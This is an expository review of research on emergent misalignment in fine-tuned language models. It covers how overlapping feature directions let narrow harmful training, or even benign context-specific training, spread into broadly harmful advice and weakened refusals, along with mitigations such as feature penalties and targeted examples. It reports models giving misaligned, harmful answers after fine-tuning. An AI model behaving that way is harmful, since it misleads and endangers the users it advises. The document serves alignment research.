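Comparing representations before and after near-miss training requires a measure of how separate two concepts are. Researchers use three methods: measuring the angle between the directions that represent them, training a classifier to read the concepts from the representations, and changing one concept to see whether the other also changes. These methods can give different results for the same model.

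### Angles, probes and interventions

If a is a model's direction for insecure code and b its direction for malice, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

A cosine similarity near 1 between two concepts' directions means that moving a representation towards one concept also moves it towards the other. Concepts can still be dependent when their directions are at right angles, which gives a value of 0. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves this with points spread evenly over a sphere. The upward and eastward directions are at right angles, yet a point near the top of the sphere can't also be far to the east, so one coordinate carries information about the other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that perpendicular directions can also interact as a representation passes through the network, so intervening on one can change how strongly the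 model represents the other.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a model's representations. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) use probes to measure four things. One of their examples is how BERT represents gender and profession in short biographies. They first pick out a small set of directions meant to contain all the information about gender, then train probes on those directions and on the rest of the representation.

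| Measure | What the probe predicts | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Gender, from the gender directions | High accuracy |
| Leakage | Gender, from the rest | No better than always choosing the commoner gender |
| Purity | Profession, from the gender directions | Many errors |
| Interference | Profession, from the rest | Few errors |

Two methods of choosing the gender directions, an ordinary linear classifier and a concept-erasure method called LEACE, both achieved the best possible retention. A probe could still recover much information about gender outside the classifier's directions, but almost none outside LEACE's. BERT therefore stores gender redundantly, and more than one set of directions can be identified as the gender directions. The angle between the directions for gender and profession depends partly on which set the researcher found.

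The third kind of measurement is an intervention called steering, in which researchers push a representation along a direction and watch the output. According to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), this can verify that a direction has the effect its name suggests. To test separation, a researcher would push a model towards insecure code and count malicious answers, then push it towards malicious answers and count insecure code. Of the three kinds, this comes closest to measuring spillover, but a strong push can make the model incoherent, so researchers have to limit how hard they push.

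### What a model encodes and what it uses

A probe shows that a representation contains information, but the model may not use it. Suppose a model encodes malice as a number m and insecurity as a number s, on perpendicular directions, and its later layers respond only to m + s. A probe could read both numbers perfectly, but the model would still respond to very insecure, innocent code as it does to malice.

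*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a gap of this kind in real models. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The study tested how well probes could still separate harmful from harmless requests at two points, the last word of the request and the end of the fixed formatting between the request and the answer.

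The separation survived at the end of the request. At the later point, in models whose refusals had weakened, a probe trained on the original model kept a median of 38% of its separation, while a new probe trained on each fine-tuned model kept 67%. Some of the apparent loss therefore occurred because the separation moved to directions that the old probe didn't cover.

The harmful and harmless requests came from different sources, so the probes might have picked up differences in length or style. But on XSTest's matched prompts, 96% to 99% of the separation at the end of the request remained. The models still represented the difference between killing a Python process and killing a person, but that difference was smaller at the point where they began to answer.

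Probe accuracy can fail to show the effects of near-miss training. If a probe separates two concepts almost perfectly before training, its accuracy can hardly rise afterwards, even if the training greatly changes how the model uses those concepts.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain spillover by the geometry of features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Let feature i have a direction dᵢ of length 1, and let its strength in a representation h be dᵢ·h. A training step that strengthens feature i by moving h a distance η along dᵢ also changes the strength of feature j, by

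η dᵢ·dⱼ = η cos(dᵢ, dⱼ).

If the cosine between features i and j is 0.3, feature j rises 30% as much as feature i, even though no training example required it to. Training on bad medical advice would therefore also strengthen any harmful behaviour whose direction is close to that of bad advice, and nothing in those examples would weaken it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified some of the features involved in emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each representation into a few active features from a list of 2.1 million. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, steered the model with each of about 1,000 features that had become more active, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

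The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. It also responds to role-play prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. Adding it to GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced them. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm or satire.

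Their explanation is that the model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. Bad advice is more probable from a bad character, so strengthening that character reduces the training loss. The model then also acquires the character's other traits. In the linear model's terms, the character is a second feature that fits the training answers as well as the narrow behaviour does.

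Different features affect different kinds of bad behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of a training set was bad, even though the measured misalignment rate was still zero. Behavioural tests can therefore miss changes inside the model.

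A model could in principle learn the bad advice without the character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found a direction for the narrow behaviour alone by adding a penalty for departures from the original model's predictions. The general direction achieved a lower training loss than the narrow one and was more robust to perturbation. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for text like that used in the model's original training.

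A small calculation suggests why a narrow solution costs more. Let h represent a medical question and h′ a question about something else, both with length 1 and with a cosine similarity of 0.9. The model's tendency to give a bad answer changes by w·h, where w is the change in its weights. The smallest change that raises this tendency by 1 for the medical question is w = h. It also raises the tendency by 0.9 for the other question. To leave the other question unaffected, the model needs

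w = (h − 0.9h′) / (1 − 0.9²),

which has a length of 1/√0.19, or about 2.3. The narrow solution takes more than twice as large a change. If the cosine similarity were 0.5, it would take a change only 15% larger.

Gradient descent on the medical question alone moves the weights along h and so reaches the general solution. Adding an example that pairs h′ with a good answer leads gradient descent to the narrow solution instead. As in the retrained Waterbirds network, only the weights applied to the representations change, and h and h′ remain exactly as similar as before.

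Other work has also found that different harmful datasets lead to much the same internal change. MATS, a research training programme, describes a project that misaligned Qwen2.5-14B with nine very small adapters. Six contributed to general misalignment, and two specialised in the fine-tuning domain. A direction taken from one misaligned model could also be used to remove misaligned behaviour from models trained on other datasets. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* found similar overlap in the weight changes. It also found that models with weights partway between those of two misaligned models were still harmful.

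This change may not be a stable property of language models. *An Emergent Mirage* concludes that analyses of models' internals offer only limited evidence of a stable signature. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an attempted replication by Schreiber and Goldstein, in which only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across training runs. The general solution may be easier to reach in some models than in others.

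### Good advice in the wrong context

Overlap can cause harm even when every training example is good. Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned four models on answers that suited their context, then tested the models in contexts where the same behaviour would be wrong. They call the resulting errors context confusion.

The researchers used three pairs of contexts. In the first, the training answers recommended keeping and sharing research data, and the test questions were about people's private data. In the second, the training answers selected farm animals by sex, and the test questions were about equal treatment of people. In the third, the training answers described dangerous acts in settings such as boxing matches and wildlife documentaries, and the test questions were about people's safety. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions for each pair. The researchers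 removed the training examples that a judge model labeled as misaligned, generally fewer than 1%.

One training question is whether a wildlife survey should filter out background signals before storing its recordings, and the training answer is to keep the raw sound. The matching test question is whether a smart-home service should get explicit consent before it keeps background sounds. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B recommended getting consent. After fine-tuning, it recommended keeping the raw recordings and noted that background noise can reveal whether anyone is at home.

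The table shows the share of misaligned answers before and after fine-tuning.

| Test questions | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 0.6% → 34.4% | 1.6% → 29.2% | 3.0% → 43.6% | 3.4% → 51.1% |
| Privacy | 1.0% → 11.9% | 0.2% → 15.3% | 2.4% → 31.2% | 2.2% → 28.2% |
| Physical safety | 6.9% → 18.3% | 6.3% → 17.0% | 25.8% → 31.4% | 20.9% → 27.2% |

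An answer counted as misaligned if the judge scored it at least 70 out of 100 for misalignment, and the pattern was the same with cut-offs from 50 to 90. But the judge could be strict: the smart-home answer scored 78 although it also said to keep the archive under the homeowner's control. Some of the answers counted as misaligned are careless rather than malicious.

The damage was mostly confined to the matching context. The main exception was Llama 3.2 3B, which gave misaligned answers to 13% of the privacy questions after training on dangerous acts. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, no fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time, so a developer who screened every training example and then ran the standard tests would probably have missed the problem.

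Shared wording explains only part of the effect. When the researchers had a model reword the privacy questions to look as different as possible, misalignment fell but stayed well above its original level. The effect also doesn't require specially written data. The researchers found 391 examples in Dolly, a public instruction dataset, in which the answer properly chooses between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if one doesn't want a flat tyre. Training on these raised misalignment on questions about fairness between groups of people more than training on 391 random Dolly examples did.

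### General and targeted examples

Bakman and colleagues then tried to prevent context confusion by adding between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 about research data. Misalignment on the privacy questions stayed high even with 4,000, and didn't fall steadily as more were added. General safety data helped modestly in a few other cases, such as the Qwen models on equal treatment.

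Good answers to questions from the affected context worked much better. About 50 were enough to return misalignment on privacy questions to its original level. Equal-treatment questions needed 25, and physical-safety questions needed 50 for the Qwen models and 10 for the Llama models, which had started with much higher rates of misalignment.

These targeted examples are similar to near misses because they resemble the training questions in form but differ in context and call for a different answer. The general safety examples differ from the training questions in many ways at once. Fifty targeted examples make up only about 5% of the training set, but that may be enough because, as with ContextLift's copies, the contexts are easy to tell apart.

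The researchers split one set of questions into the targeted examples and the final test, so both came from the same generator. Privacy questions from real users might need more than 50 examples. A developer also has to find out which context is at risk before writing any examples. ContextLift avoids that search by taking situations from the training data, but here that data doesn't contain the vulnerable situations.

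Putting good examples in the prompt instead of the training set also helped. Between 2 and 32 of them nearly eliminated the problem, except for Llama 3 8B on equal treatment, so the models could evidently still give suitable answers. An instruction to distinguish carefully between contexts was less reliable. It lowered misalignment on privacy by up to six percentage points but sometimes raised it on the other questions.

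### How the overlap produces the error

To study the error in the models' representations, Bakman and colleagues computed a misalignment direction for each of the three test contexts, using the usual difference of averages. Adding a direction computed this way to the original model caused coherent misaligned answers more often than adding a random direction did.

The three directions had cosine similarities near 0 with one another. In earlier work on emergent misalignment, directions from different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8. A single persona or direction for evil therefore doesn't explain context confusion.

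Next, they measured how fine-tuning moved each question. Let h be the original model's representation of the question's last word fragment at a given layer, and ĥ the fine-tuned model's. The shift is

δ = ĥ − h.

The researchers averaged the shifts that training had caused in the research questions, then added the average shift to the privacy test questions in the original model. This was enough to bring out the wrong advice, and misalignment rose significantly more than with a random shift.

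In the original model, the research test questions were almost as similar to the privacy test questions as to one another, and much less similar to questions from Dolly or XSTest. The shifts of the research and privacy questions were also far more alike than the shifts in the comparisons with Dolly and XSTest. Similar inputs move in similar ways because, in a linear layer that turns h into hW, changing the weights by ΔW moves the output by hΔW.

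To test whether the initial similarity causes the error, Bakman and colleagues reduced it during training. They averaged the original model's representations of the test questions at each layer to get μ, then replaced each training-question representation h with

h − λμ,

where λ sets the strength of the subtraction. This substantially reduced misalignment in most settings.

The subtraction also made the training answers harder to learn. Averaged across the models, the loss on those answers fell from 3.99 to 1.32 with the subtraction and to 0.94 without it, so the subtraction preserved about 88% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning.

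This is the most direct evidence that overlap between representations causes spillover. But with the subtraction, the model trains on altered representations and later runs on ordinary ones. This mismatch alone might keep some of the learned behaviour from appearing, even on questions about research data. Subtracting an unrelated vector of the same size would show how much the mismatch contributes, and testing the model's research advice without the subtraction would show how much of the learned behaviour it had kept.

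### Acting on features directly

If overlapping features cause spillover, a developer could try to control them during training instead of looking for better examples. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) removes chosen directions from the model's representations during training. It replaces a representation h with h − (d·h)d, where d is a direction of length 1, so the model can't use that direction to fit the data.

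Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, leave the features in place but penalise changes in the harmful direction. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice and looked for features that had changed. They kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the original model again with the loss

L = L_task + λ × average of [Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² + Σ max(0, zₘ⁰ − zₘ)²].

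Here zₖ is the strength of a feature that rises with misalignment, zₘ is the strength of a feature that falls with it, and the superscript 0 marks the original model's values. The penalty is zero unless zₖ rises above its original value or zₘ falls below its original value.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to general questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% and barely changed how often the model gave bad financial advice. A penalty a hundred times as strong reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing all the layers after the one with the penalty worked better. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, with little extra incoherence.

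The same 20 features also worked for other subjects. Across six kinds of harmful training data, strongly penalising them reduced misalignment by an average of 93%. Penalising random features had little or no effect. At similar levels of skill on the training task, the method removed more misalignment than inoculation prompting, two kinds of steering or a general penalty for departing from the original model. The comparison didn't include concept ablation.

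Misalignment gradually returned after several passes through the training data, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this, but restoring the original model's representation at the penalised layer for each generated word eliminated the misalignment. The harmful signal was therefore reaching that layer through features that weren't penalised. The researchers searched again and found new features, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

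Removing a concept's direction probably falls short because the model stores the concept redundantly. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) found the same weakness in image models. The study compared two ways to stop a classifier from using a spurious feature, which were removing the feature's direction from the representation and training the classifier on edited images. On the study's measure of improvement, removal scored 53.4 and edited images scored 84.7 in one task. In another task, which used photographs of faces, the scores were 22.6 and 70.6. The model had spread the feature over several directions, so removing one left the others. Training on edited images taught the classifier to ignore the feature wherever it appeared.

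A third approach prepares a model in advance for training on harmful data. In a proof-of-concept experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, each of five rounds began by training a fresh adapter on bad medical advice. The adapter was then frozen, and the underlying model was trained with it attached to behave like the original model on prompts outside medicine. Alternate batches trained the underlying model toward the same behavior without the adapter. New adapters trained on harmful data caused less misalignment after this preparation than before it, including when the data concerned finance or sport, which the preparation had not covered.

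A much simpler option is to train less. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models learn to write insecure code before they become broadly misaligned. Training GPT-4o at 3% of the usual learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

The next table compares the methods that have both results. "Skill" means the behaviour in the fine-tuning data, which is itself harmful in these experiments.

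| Method and training data | Misalignment removed | Skill kept |
|---|---|---|
| Feature penalty, six datasets | 93% | 96% |
| Five rounds of preparation, medical advice | 58% | 82% |
| Five rounds of preparation, financial advice | 49% | 102% |
| Five rounds of preparation, sports advice | 59% | 101% |
| Low learning rate, insecure code | 77% | 98% |

The models and tests differ across rows, so small gaps between results mean little. The feature penalty looks strongest, but it requires a misaligned model to find the features and a sparse autoencoder to describe them.

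Training less may not always work. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning schedules on one model and dataset, and none improved broad alignment while keeping training loss similar or lower. The two results are compatible if a model can already write insecure code reliably while its loss is still falling. Schreiber and Goldstein's replication also tested early stopping, which removed misalignment in one model but only suppressed its expression in another.

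All these results come from general test questions, so they don't show whether a cue from the training data, such as a coding template, would bring the misalignment back.

### The link that remains untested

The case for using near misses to separate concepts is that they make representations more distinct, and that more distinct representations reduce spillover. Bakman and colleagues' subtraction experiment supports the second claim, but there is much less evidence for the first.

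Lu and colleagues come closest to testing whether training on near misses reduces overlap inside the model. Their contrastive stage made the representations of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes substantially less similar, but its loss directly trains the representations to separate. Chen and colleagues use a similar loss at the final layer, which pushes a harmful request and a look-alike apart more strongly when their representations are more similar. Greater separation after such training shows that the loss worked, but not that near misses would have the same effect in ordinary fine-tuning, where the loss depends only on the model's answers. Lu and colleagues' training examples also weren't minimal pairs.

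Ordinary training can push representations apart. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) tracked the similarity between the representations of paired word fragments as a language model learned to associate them. Pairs with moderate initial similarity (0.55 to 0.75) became less similar after the model's accuracy levelled off. This resembles acquired distinctiveness in people, but the model was learning to link the two members of each pair, not to respond to them differently.

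A full test would train on minimal pairs with an ordinary fine-tuning loss and measure both representations and spillover before and after training. None of these studies does all of this, so it remains untested whether near misses reduce spillover by making representations more distinct. The calculation with h and h′ shows that near misses could instead reduce spillover by changing only how later layers use those representations.

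Bakman and colleagues measured representations in models fine-tuned on the research data, and found separately that 50 privacy examples prevented the error. Measuring the similarity of research and privacy questions in their models, trained with and without those 50 examples, would help distinguish the two explanations. A model trained with 50 general safety examples instead would serve as the control.
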